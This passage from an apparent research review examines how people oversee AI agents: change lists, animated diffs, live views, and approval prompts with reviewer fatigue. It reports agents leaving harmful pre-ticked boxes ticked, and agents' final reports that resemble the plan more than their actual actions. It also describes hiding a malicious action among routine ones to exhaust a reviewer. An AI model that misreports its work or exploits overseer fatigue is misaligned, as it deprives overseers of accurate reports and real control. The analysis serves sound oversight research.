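| Time pressure, from 1 to 10 | 6.8 with the list, 6.4 without; no significant difference | 5.1 with the list, 6.2 without |
| Accuracy of classification | No significant difference | Not part of the job |
| Aircraft hitting the ship | More often with the list | Not part of the job |
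| Share of time spent looking at the list | 2.4% | 11.5% |

When people only had to detect changes, the list greatly reduced the number they missed. The difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. When they also had to classify aircraft and defend the ship, the list did not improve detection and made the defence worse.

The figures for missed changes in the multitasking experiment are probably too low. Vallières and colleagues counted a change as detected if the participant did anything with the aircraft in the next 15 seconds, so someone who happened to recheck an aircraft's classification at the right moment would get credit for a change they hadn't noticed. The researchers suggest this as the reason people without the list missed far more changes in the supposedly easier experiment. This scoring could also hide a small effect of the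 list on detection. It doesn't affect the count of hits on the ship, which is the clearest evidence of harm.

### Why another place to look can hurt

The eye-tracking data don't fit well with the obvious explanation that people were reading the list when they should have been watching the radar. Participants with several jobs spent very little time on the list, and they were no more likely than the other group to miss a change because they never looked at it.

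The increase was in changes that people with the list looked at but still missed. In these cases, they looked at the aircraft on the radar for an average of 0.57 seconds, compared with 0.67 seconds in the group without the list. They also spent half a second looking at the change's entry in the list. Vallières and colleagues conclude that people had too little attention left to compare, understand and act on what they saw.

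The way the researchers counted may partly explain this result. A glance at a change's row in the list also counted as looking at the change, and only one group had a list. The eye tracker registered any glance within 50 pixels, which could cover several rows in a table of text.

The researchers use a model of attention called NSEEV to explain why people made little use of the list. In this model, whether someone notices an event depends on how much it stands out, how much effort it takes to look where it appears, how strongly they expect to see something there, and how valuable the information is. In the multitasking experiment, the list did badly on all four. Critical rows looked like any others, and the list was on the far side of the screen from the attributes people needed for classification. People may have expected to see changes on the radar first, and the list was useful for only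 one of their jobs. They may also have had to keep making a small extra decision about whether to check the list.

Neither lack of practice nor growing distrust seems to be the cause. Use of the tool would have risen over the session as people learned it, or fallen as they came to distrust it, but it stayed roughly constant. When detection was their only job, people used the list to choose nearly half of the aircraft they inspected, compared with about one in eight in the multitasking experiment.

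The two experiments differed in how easy it was to check an entry, as well as in workload. In the detection-only version, the computer classified the aircraft, so one click on a row showed whether its aircraft was now hostile. In the multitasking version, someone who clicked on a row still had to read five attributes and count the threatening ones. The list may therefore have helped partly because entries were easy to check, as well as because people had time to read it. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that kept the other jobs but let the computer classify the aircraft.

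The same laboratory had earlier found similar drawbacks after interruptions. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) gave 62 students several jobs in the simulation and interrupted half the scenarios for 24 seconds with questions about the mission. One group had a list of changes, another had a timeline of approaching aircraft, and the third had neither.

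People with the list took 2.6 seconds to make their first click after the interruption, compared with 2.1 seconds for people without a tool. They also reported a higher mental load, and they looked at the list only 5% of the time in the 40 seconds after the interruption. The delay is short, but a record of missed changes should be most useful right after an interruption.

The experiment couldn't show that benefit, though, because Hodgetts and colleagues made sure no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption or in the 20 seconds before or after it. They wanted to measure the effect of breaking someone's concentration separately from the effect of missing an important event. Their result therefore estimates the list's drawbacks when it contains no urgent changes.

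### From aircraft to an agent's actions

A list like CHEX could record an agent's changes too. In the invoice run, step 23 might become a row with the time, the packaging supplier's name and the words "bank account number changed". Clicking the row could open the supplier's record at that field. Sorting the rows by record would show whether the agent had changed one supplier's record or forty. This would help the accountant notice the change, find it and estimate its extent, even if she had been away when it happened.

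The comparison is weaker for the overseer's other tasks. A simulated aircraft has only a few attributes, and a fixed rule determines whether it is hostile. Participants never had to ask why it had turned, but the accountant needs to know why the account number changed. Like a diff, the row doesn't show the invoice that prompted the edit or where the next payment will go. A fuller trace of an agent's run can include some of this context, but it takes longer to read.

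Shared documents may be a closer comparison, because their changes also come from someone pursuing a goal. *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* (Tam and Greenberg, 2006) studies how people keep track of changes that others make at different times. GroupLab's related project on shared diagrams, *Change Awareness in 2-D Graphical Development Tools*, notes that people may also have to work out whether a change matters to them and how to deal with it. The list in the 2005 radar experiment contained only changes that mattered, so its users did not have to judge whether each one did.

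It is also harder to decide which of an agent's changes to list. The designers of a radar display can specify in advance which changes in speed, course or altitude are significant. An agent may alter almost any file or record it can reach, and a rule written for invoices could leave out a change to a supplier's bank details. Listing every change avoids such omissions but produces a list more like the one in the multitasking experiment, where most rows were harmless and all looked alike. Vallières and colleagues suggest putting the most important changes at the top or colouring them more strongly, but warn that automatic ranking makes mistakes and that people can come to rely on it too much.

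Unlike a radar operator, an overseer can often wait until the run is over before reading the list. An accountant who reads the list after the run, with nothing else to do, is like the students who only had to detect changes. If she keeps it open beside her own work during the run, she is more like the students defending the ship, whose results give little reason to expect the list to help her catch more.

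## Animating the change from a request to an AI's response

A smooth transition shows a change in the display itself, rather than in a list of past changes beside it. Supporters value smooth transitions mainly for showing which old element became which new one. When a table re-sorts instantly, a reader has to search for the row she was reading. If the rows slide to their new positions, she can follow hers by eye, without having to remember where it was or work out which of two similar rows it is. These animations are usually much shorter than the dissolves that people missed in photographs, and many highlight what they change.

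### Animated charts

Much of the early evidence comes from charts. Heer and Robertson (2007), in *Animated Transitions in Statistical Data Graphics*, designed transitions between common chart types, such as from a pie chart to a bar chart. In two controlled experiments, the animations significantly helped people follow individual items and estimate how much values had changed. Shanmugasundaram, Irani and Gutwin (2007), in *Can smooth view transitions facilitate perceptual constancy in node-link diagrams?*, tested diagrams that show items as points joined by lines. People made half as many errors when the view moved smoothly as when it jumped, and short transitions worked as well as long ones.

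*Effectiveness of Animation in Trend Visualization*, by Robertson, Fernandez and colleagues, compared animated trends with still charts of the same trends. People answered questions, such as which group had grown most, more slowly and less accurately when they used the animated version.

*Design Guidelines for Animated Data Visualization Based on Perceptual Capacity Limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons why animations often disappoint. They tend to move many objects at once, although people can generally follow only three or four, and each frame disappears before the viewer can study it. The second problem matters less for a transition between two charts, because the final chart stays on the screen. In an animated trend, the earlier values are gone when the movement stops.

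### When an animation carries more information

An older objection concerns what researchers compare animations with. Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, reviewed experiments that used animations to teach how complex systems work, from electronic circuits to Newton's laws. They concluded that something other than the animation caused most of the apparent successes.

Animation usually made no difference to learning when the animation and static groups had the same information and the same activities. In one study of the circulatory system, though, the animated diagrams of the heart showed the paths that blood takes, and the static diagram left them out. In another, school students learned Pythagoras' theorem best from a continuous animation, but only that version showed the small movements between the main steps. Some experiments also let the animation group control the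 display or predict what would happen next, both of which help people learn even without animation.

Tversky and colleagues think animations often fail because they are too fast or too complicated for people to perceive accurately. For example, painters drew the legs of galloping horses incorrectly for centuries, although they could watch horses as often as they liked. People also tend to think of a continuous event as a series of separate steps. A row of still pictures shows those steps directly, and a reader can look back at any of them.

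The review covers teaching, so it doesn't show that transitions in an interface are useless. Tversky and colleagues consider animation promising for showing a reorientation in time or space, although researchers had rarely tested this use in controlled experiments. Their objection is most useful here as a check on later studies, which should give both groups the same information. Jiang and colleagues add that viewing time should also be equal, because some animations appeared to help only when people spent longer looking at them.

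### Separating movement from colour

One experiment on document histories nearly meets these conditions, because it tested animation and highlighting separately and together. *Using Text Animated Transitions to Support Navigation in Document Histories* (Chevalier, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2010) describes Diffamation, a system that animates the change from one version of a text to the next. It first finds the inserted and deleted characters, as an ordinary diff does. Deleted text then shrinks away, inserted text grows into place, and unchanged words slide to their new positions.

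The system also colours the insertions and deletions. The colour on a deletion appears slightly before the text starts to shrink, so the reader can see where the deletion is about to happen. The colour on an insertion stays for a moment after the movement ends. A transition takes at most half a second, and less if the text doesn't have far to move.

Sixteen people used the system to follow one sentence through several versions of a Wikipedia article. For each new version, they had to decide whether the sentence had changed. They could flip back to the previous version or ask the software to point out the sentence there again. Each person used all four combinations of the display, with or without animation and with or without colour.

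| Display | Average time | Wrong answers | Flips between versions, per comparison | Requests to see the sentence's place again, per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant change, no colour | 4.3 seconds | 2.8% | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Animation, no colour | 2.2 seconds | 3.2% | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Instant change with colour | 2.2 seconds | 1.6% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Animation with colour | 1.6 seconds | 1.5% | 0.14 | 0.02 |

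Either animation or colour cut the time roughly in half, and people were fastest with both. Adding colour to the animation also halved the share of wrong answers, but adding animation to the colour hardly changed it. Chevalier and colleagues conclude that colour helped people spot changes and animation helped them keep track of where the sentence was. The last column supports the conclusion about animation, because people rarely needed to see the sentence's place again when the text was animated.

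The error rates are low partly because the sentence changed in only 11% of comparisons, so a person who never reported a change would have been wrong 11% of the time. These error rates therefore can't be compared with the rates at which people missed changes in photographs, where nearly every trial contained a change.

The benefit of animation also depended on how far the sentence moved. When edits elsewhere in the article left the sentence where it was, people took about the same time with all four displays. When it moved by up to two lines, people were faster with coloured animation than with colour alone. When it moved further, the difference between those two displays was not statistically significant.

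When an agent changes an account number in a supplier's record, the number stays in the same field, so a smooth transition would probably add little to a display that already marks the old and new digits in colour. A transition is more useful in the reconciliation spreadsheet, where the agent might insert three rows and push everything below them down the page.

Chevalier and colleagues recommend animation for browsing quickly through many versions, and a static diff for comparing two of them in detail. Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred the coloured animation to the other displays, and all of them said they would like it alongside their current diff tools.

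### Seven ways to connect a request with a response

Diffamation compares two versions of the same text, so it can match them character by character. A request and an AI's response are harder to match because they may have no words in common, such as when someone asks for a picture of an angry brown dog and receives an image.

*AInimation* (Wu and Masson, 2026) extends smooth transitions to this case. Most chatbots show their text word by word only because language models generate it in that order. Wu and Masson argue that this does little to help people review a response, since it forces them to read from the beginning. They would rather use the same few seconds to show how the parts of the request turn into parts of the response.

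To decide what such animations should show, they examined 800 real pairs of requests and responses, 200 for each of four combinations of text and images. They found seven kinds of relationship between request and response and designed an animation for each.

| Relationship | Example | Animation |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The user asks for a story about Alice | "Alice" slides from the request to each place where the name appears in the story |
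| Alteration | The user asks the AI to fix the grammar of an email | Deleted characters fade out on a red background and added ones fade in on green |
| Reconceptualization | The user mentions cats and dogs, and the story calls them "the animals" | The original words move and turn into the new ones |
| Structure | The user asks for exactly five sentences | The instruction turns into an outline that lies over the finished text for a while |
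| Internal reference | "He" in the request refers to a person named earlier in it | The pronoun and the name light up in the same colour |
| External reference | "Jaguar" could mean a car or an animal | The word turns into a picture or description of the assumed meaning, then dissolves into the response |
| Extraneous material | The AI adds a follow-up question | The addition fades in at the very end |

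A reuse animation takes 1.5 seconds, and a reconceptualization takes two seconds because the words also change shape. If a response needed all seven animations, the transition would last about six seconds. Moving elements speed up gradually and slow down as they arrive, which makes them easier to follow.

### Testing the animations with equal viewing time

Wu and Masson then ran three experiments with the same 16 people, aged 18 to 26. Each person did some tasks with an animation and others with a response that appeared instantly. The researchers had also tried showing text word by word, but in early tests it gave people less time with the finished response and didn't help them.

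Both conditions gave people the same total viewing time before the response disappeared and they answered from memory. The animated version left the finished response on screen for three seconds after the animation ended. If the animation lasted five seconds, the instant version showed the finished response for all eight. This addresses the concern about viewing time and, if anything, favours the instant version.

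The first experiment tested whether people could locate elements of the request in the response. Before each transition, the software highlighted two elements for three seconds, and participants later clicked where those elements had ended up. Each element could appear several times, so some trials required as many as eight clicks.

The second experiment tested how accurately participants could judge the extent of a change. They watched one area of a text or image, then said how many words or objects the AI had removed and how many it had added, choosing a number from 0 to 10 for each. Wu and Masson summed the errors in the two answers.

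| Material in the request and response | Location error, instant | Location error, animated | Counting error, instant | Counting error, animated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 157 pixels | 109 pixels | 7.75 | 1.88 |
| Text to image | 69 pixels | 37 pixels | 5.81 | 2.06 |
| Image to text | 213 pixels | 159 pixels | 6.19 | 4.12 |
| Image to image | 89 pixels | 42 pixels | 1.31 | 0.31 |

People did better with the animation in every row. On average, their clicks landed 47.5 pixels closer to the target (95% confidence interval 21 to 74) on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. The paper reports this as a 43% improvement, but the averages for the four materials imply a reduction of about a third. Even with the animation, clicks in text-to-text tasks were 109 pixels off, so many probably landed on the wrong word.

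The result for counting is stronger. Participants' average error was 5.27 with the instant response and 2.09 with the animation, a reduction of 3.17 (2.03 to 4.28). Wu and Masson describe this as a 152% improvement, which is the reduction divided by the error with the animation. Dividing by the error with the instant response, as is usual, gives a reduction of about 60%.

The animation reduced the error most for text edits, by nearly six, and least for image edits, by one, though in both cases the error fell by about three-quarters. People could already count most image edits correctly without the animation, so there was little error left to reduce. One participant said images were easy to follow even in the instant condition.

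For text edits, the instant display was a very weak baseline. Guessing both numbers at random would give an average total error between 5.5 and 10, depending on the correct answers. Participants who saw the corrected text appear at once had an error of 7.75, so they may have done little better than guess. They had to remember the original wording and compare it with the new text in a few seconds, and the animation removed most of that work.

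### Colour, movement or both

The edit animation showed the change gradually and marked deleted words in red and added words in green, while the instant display had no marks. Participants may have counted more accurately because the text changed smoothly, because they could count coloured words, or for both reasons.

The objection that Tversky and colleagues raised in 2002 also applies here. Viewing time was equal in the two conditions, but the animation gave viewers more information because it showed which words used to be there, which the final text alone does not.

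The missing comparison is a static diff that appears instantly and keeps its red and green marks on screen for the same eight seconds. A viewer could count the marked words and check the total. The results of Chevalier and colleagues suggest that this display might do nearly as well as the animation, because colour accounted for the improvement in accuracy in their experiment. However, their participants were deciding whether a sentence had changed, which is a different task from counting edits, so the share of the 60% that comes from the colours is unknown.

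The location experiment gives clearer support for movement because its animations moved elements from the request to the response without using the red and green edit marks. But the software had highlighted the two elements in red and orange in the request, and a static display could have kept those colours on the matching words or objects in the response. Viewers would then have seen the locations immediately and had several seconds to memorise them.

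Wu and Masson conclude that carefully designed, slower animations may be preferable to instant responses. Their results support this for instant responses that don't mark what changed, as in many AI products, but don't show that a developer should choose an animation over a diff.

Because the response disappeared after three seconds, the results show what people can pick up at a glance. In oversight, an accountant who suspects a problem can keep the supplier's record open as long as she likes, and with more time animation's advantage could shrink or disappear. A longer look helps more with a static display that has lasting marks than with an animation that has already finished.

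### Confidence when every response is correct

Participants' task in the third experiment came closest to judging whether the AI had done the right thing. They saw a highlighted instruction, such as one to change only a particular sentence, then rated how confident they were that the response had followed it. Wu and Masson told them that an imperfect AI had written the responses, so that they would check each one, but every response followed its instruction.

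With the animation, confidence was 0.62 points higher on a five-point scale (0.18 to 1.07). The increase was largest for edits, at 1.5 points, and was 0.75 points for structural requirements such as a fixed number of sentences. The paper also reports good evidence of an increase for reconceptualization, at 0.88 points, but the confidence interval (-1.5 to 1.51) includes zero. The results for external references were inconclusive and don't rule out a decrease.

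Wu and Masson describe this as people being 20% better at verifying responses. The experiment can't establish that, because high confidence was always the right answer. An animation that only made people more trusting would have produced the same result. To measure judgment, the researchers would have to include responses that broke the instruction, the ones that matter most to an overseer, and check whether people were less confident in them.

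The software builds these animations after the model has responded, by matching parts of the finished response with parts of the request, so they show nothing about how the model produced the response. Viewers who mistake them for a look at the model's reasoning may trust a response more than they should. One of Wu and Masson's participants enjoyed seeing "a bit of behind the scenes". Jiang and colleagues cite several studies in which people overestimated how much they had learned from animations, apparently because the material felt easy to perceive.

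The counting and location experiments avoid this problem because they measured errors as well as confidence. In both, people who saw the animation were more confident and more accurate.

### Finding the connections automatically

For these animations to work in a product, software has to decide which parts of a request and response belong together. Wu and Masson built a simple version with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which reads both texts and lists the elements to animate. They ran it ten times on each of ten pairs of texts and checked the results by hand.

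All of the reuse animations were accurate, as were 98% of those for internal references. Accuracy was 83% for reconceptualization, 77% for structure, 62% for edits and 59% for external references. The researchers didn't test the system with images.

They considered most of the inaccurate animations pointless rather than misleading. In one case, the software marked the word "girl" as needing an explanation. It also labelled some passages as edited when they had changed so much that another kind of animation would have suited them better.

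The accuracy score is the share of the software's animations that were correct. Edits it failed to animate do not lower the score, although for an overseer a missed edit is usually worse than an unnecessary animation. For ordinary text edits, a conventional diff is more reliable because it can find every changed character without a language model. The model is more useful where the wording changes but the meaning carries over, or where words turn into a picture.

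The software also adds a substantial delay before the animation starts. Wu and Masson call their method naive and expect faster models and better techniques to improve it. They also acknowledge that 16 young people may not represent other users, that their tasks may not match what people need in practice, and that watching animations all day could become tiring. Every participant preferred the animated responses, but one found them a little distracting and two wanted them slower. The software lets users pause and rewind, though the experiments didn't test those controls.

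### From one response to a run of 40 steps

Each trial in these experiments consisted of one request and one response, and participants knew in advance which element, area or instruction to watch. Someone overseeing an agent has neither advantage. In the invoice run, the accountant asks the agent to reconcile the month's invoices, and the agent responds with a short summary. An animation could connect "invoices" in the request with "61 invoices" in the summary, but it couldn't show the new bank account number, because neither text mentions it.

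To be useful here, the animation would have to show what the agent changed. When the accountant opened the supplier's record, the old account number could fade out on red while the new one faded in on green. This might catch her eye, but she would still need a reason to open the record, and the new number would look ordinary once the colours faded.

Wu and Masson show extraneous material last so that users can concentrate on what they asked for. This makes sense when the addition is a friendly closing remark, but for an overseer, the things nobody asked for may be the most important. If the summary included "updated one supplier's details", the software would probably class this as extraneous and fade it in with no special mark. It might stand out because everything else had stopped moving, but the experiments didn't test whether people notice unrequested additions.

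Longer runs also contain more changes than people can follow at once. Wu and Masson suggest moving elements along curved paths and grouping those that move in the same direction, but several participants found the animations most useful when few elements moved. If an agent changed 40 supplier records, the accountant couldn't track 40 moving numbers. She would see the extent of the change much faster from a count of the changed records.

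A single animation from the start of a run to its end would also hide the order of events. Chevalier and colleagues faced a similar problem with document histories. Their software has no record of the order of edits within a version, and an invented order could mislead the reader, so it animates all the edits within a version together and plays the versions one after another. An agent's trace does record the order, so software could give each step its own short transition. At two seconds per step, the invoice run would take 80 seconds to watch, and the change to the bank account would take up two of them.

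The accountant could save most of that time if she saw only the transition for the record she was checking. The evidence from Diffamation favours a short transition that colours what changes, followed by a static diff for checking the digits.

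## Watching an agent live and answering its approval prompts

To stop a harmful action, an overseer has to catch it as it happens or just before. Live views and approval prompts give her that chance, but unlike a diff or a list read after the run, they require her to look at times set by the agent's progress.

### Two panels that change at once

Agents that operate a web browser often come with a split screen. One panel shows the agent's text, such as its plan and a running account of its steps. The other shows the browser as the agent loads pages and fills in fields.

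At step 23 of the invoice run, the text panel might show "Updating supplier details" while the account number changes in the browser. If the accountant is reading the text, she misses the moment the number changes. If she is watching the browser, she may see the number change but not the agent's reason for changing it.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people oversee an agent on a screen like this. Dark patterns are manipulative page designs, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a registration form that only looks compulsory. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one dark pattern.

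Six agents first used the sites without human help. Some recognised a problem and carried on anyway. Two noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, and left it ticked. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

In the second phase, 22 people each did eight of the tasks themselves and oversaw Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, which spared them long waits and kept its behaviour the same for everyone. They could pause a recording, let it play, which counted as approving the agent's actions, or skip the task, which counted as objecting. Nobody told them that the study was about dark patterns.

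The table lists the five patterns that Operator had stopped to ask about, then averages the other 11.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected by default | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
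| Average of the other 11 patterns | 90% | 98% |

Tang and colleagues write that oversight made people less likely to fall for the patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10 tasks, no difference in 4 and a decline in 2.

Operator had avoided the other 11 patterns unaided, so participants could do well on those tasks by letting the recording play. The five patterns listed separately are a better measure of what the human contributed, provided that Operator behaved in the recordings as it had in the first phase. The average avoidance rate for these five was 33% for people working alone and 54% for people overseeing the agent. That is a sizeable gain, but overseers still fell for nearly half of these manipulations. Each percentage for a single pattern comes from only about 11 people, so the decline for registration could easily be chance.

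Much of the gain came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from manipulations they hadn't identified. They also lost very little by stopping, whereas an accountant who cancels a reconciliation whenever something looks odd still has to reconcile the invoices.

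### Following the agent and missing the page

In interviews, eight participants described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. They could have paused the recording, but they had no reason to if they didn't know they had missed something.

Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent did what it did. One assumed the agent had bought a particular product because it was the cheapest. Tang and colleagues think this guesswork took attention away from the web page, which would be a form of inattentional blindness. But the study didn't compare the split screen with another layout, so we can't tell how many manipulations people missed because of the two panels.

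Participants also tended to look only where the agent went. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then noticed on revisiting the site that the bags might be too small. People reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. They therefore reported noticing dark patterns slightly less often when overseeing, even though they avoided them more often.

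This narrow focus is a particular problem when an agent does harm by leaving something alone. If a box stays ticked, nothing on the screen changes to draw the overseer's attention. An approval prompt for each action wouldn't help, because leaving the box alone isn't an action. The overseer would need a prompt that covers the whole form and shows what she is about to agree to.

Tang and colleagues suggest replacing the separate text panel with highlights and short explanations on the web page itself, next to each action. This would save the overseer from looking back and forth, though they haven't tested it.

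### Preventing a bad action or correcting it

A live view is useful only if the overseer can act on what she sees. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

The choice of strategy more reliably affected whether people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, those strategies didn't improve people's success at intervening as much.

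An overseer can prevent an action by changing the plan before the agent starts. If the accountant saw "update supplier records where they differ from invoices" in the agent's plan, she could delete that line, and step 23 would never occur. But if the agent only decides to edit the record when it reaches the packaging supplier's invoice, reviewing the plan won't prevent the edit.

Interviews and other qualitative evidence from the study suggest that intervention lagged behind because people needed to recognise when a risky moment called for their judgment, as well as have the controls to step in. Chen and colleagues conclude that the interface has to highlight the moments that matter in time for the person to act, and that involving her as much as possible isn't enough.

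Departures from a plan can also be hard to see later. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analyzed 5,851 recorded coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* and found that an agent's final report referred to only about one in eleven of its actions. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the actions. An overseer who approves a plan and then reads only the report could therefore wrongly believe that the agent followed the plan. The data cover only coding agents, mostly a single product.

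### An agent with a visible cursor

Showing where the agent is working can make a live view easier to follow. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Codellaborator, a programming assistant with its own mouse cursor and text caret. Both move around the code editor to show what the assistant is attending to and where it is editing. The assistant can start a conversation or change the code without waiting for a request.

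Eighteen programmers tried three versions:

| Version | Acts without a request | Visible cursor and caret | Conversations attached to a place in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Little or not at all | No | No |
| CodeGhost | Yes | No | No |
| Codellaborator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People understood the assistant's responses faster with CodeGhost than with the prompt-only version, but CodeGhost interrupted their work and left them less aware of what the AI was doing. They complained that it didn't clearly show when or where it was acting. The full version caused significantly fewer disruptions and made them more aware of the AI.

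The cursor may have helped by moving to a place before the code there changed, giving viewers time to look. Diffamation, the document-history system described earlier, similarly colours a deletion just before the text starts to shrink. The experiment can't confirm this, because the full version added local conversations as well as the cursor and caret, and Pu and colleagues didn't test these additions separately.

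Users can still miss an agent's mistakes when they know where it is working. Some participants felt they understood their own code less well when a proactive assistant wrote parts of it, and they worried about maintaining it. In the invoice run, a visible cursor would probably help the accountant notice and locate the edit at step 23. But the participants in the dark-patterns study already followed the agent too closely, and a cursor could draw people's attention even further from the rest of the page.

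### How often people say yes

An approval prompt removes the problem of timing because the agent waits for an answer. In the dark-patterns study, an inattentive participant approved by default because the recording kept playing, whereas a prompt requires a click. Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order.

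Those participants saw few such requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asks before it runs commands or modifies files, which can mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

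People can have a high approval rate even if they read every prompt carefully. If 99 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. To tell careful from careless approval, a developer would need to know how many of the approved commands were harmful.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't click yes to everything. This rate is only partly comparable to the rejection rate for single commands, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they can reject one just because they prefer another approach.

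Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step but also interrupted it more often. This suggests that some people replace prompts with monitoring rather than giving up oversight, though monitoring works only if they notice that something is wrong.

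The person who answers an approval prompt may not have been watching the agent. With Microsoft's computer-using agent, an organisation can name a supervisor to answer the agent's requests for confirmation or more information. That supervisor may have to judge step 23 without having seen the earlier steps.

### Rare dangers and long sessions

Vigilance decline is the tendency to detect fewer targets the longer a monotonous watch goes on. Separately, when targets are rare, people search less thoroughly and more readily assume that the next item is harmless, so they miss a larger share of the targets. Someone overseeing a reliable agent faces both problems, because she answers many prompts and almost all of them are for harmless actions.

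Anthropic tested how well people answer approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

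The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop is consistent with declining vigilance, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Randomizing the position of the dangerous command would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did so.

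The early figure may matter more, because people who had answered few prompts still missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so tiredness can't be the main cause. The rarity of dangerous commands may have contributed, but Anthropic didn't vary how often they appeared. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The study shows that an approval prompt can fail badly even when the harmful action is on the screen, but it doesn't show how often real users miss such actions.

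Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

### A reviewer who tires

If reviewing makes people less reliable, asking them to review more could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. Software gives each action the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically and the rest go to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends more actions for review.

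Turan wrote and labelled 125 coding actions, choosing many that were ambiguous or deceptive. He judged 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. Because these labels are one person's opinion, he also had a language model label the actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance.

He measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more raters that corrects for agreement by chance:

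κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of pairs of ratings that agree, and Pₑ is the proportion that would agree by chance, given how often the raters use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa across the three roles was 0.52. If chance agreement were 40%, for example, that would mean about 71% of pairs agreed.

The pragmatic rater judged 87 actions safe, and the cautious rater judged 45 safe. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends partly on whose idea of danger the researcher uses. A language model played all three raters, so these counts don't measure how much human reviewers would disagree.

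The simulation of fatigue is a separate calculation that uses Turan's own labels. It sets the reviewer's reliability, r, as follows:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the number she can handle before she starts to tire. The formula does not account for rest. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but her catch rate falls to half by the 50th request and to one in five from the 65th onwards.

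| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing a larger share of actions improves safety at first, because fewer dangerous actions go ahead unseen. Beyond a certain point, safety falls because the reviewer has used up her attention on harmless requests before a dangerous one arrives. Losses are high throughout, partly because the software judged these difficult actions poorly.

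An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many routine ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, Turan compared a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review with one that sent 26%. After 50 routine actions, the malicious one got past the reviewer 40% of the time under the first policy and never under the second. The second policy began to fail at around 100 routine actions.

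None of this measures real fatigue. Turan points out that the rise and fall follow from the formula he assumed, and that a real reviewer makes mistakes even when fresh. Anthropic's testers made many mistakes. The model shows that extra review can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way, but it doesn't show how much review is safest for any real team.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them harmful, and software sends the most suspicious ones to a human reviewer first. The first 20 actions she reviews include 6 of the harmful ones. Reviewing more actions would let her see more of the harmful ones, but she catches a smaller share of those she sees as her workload grows.

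| Actions sent for review | Harmful actions among them | Share she catches | Harmful actions she stops | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Reviewing 50 actions is safest with these numbers, and reviewing all 100 is worse than reviewing 20. The result depends on how fast she tires. If she caught less than 60% of the harmful actions when reviewing 50, sending her 20 would be safer.

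The reason harmful actions go ahead also changes from row to row. With 20 reviews, she never saw most of the ones that go ahead, whereas with 100 she saw every harmful action and approved six. Better selection of which actions she reviews would help more than any change in the number of reviews. If the software put 9 of the harmful actions among the first 20, and she still caught 90% of them, she would stop 8.1.

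### What a prompt asks the overseer to remember

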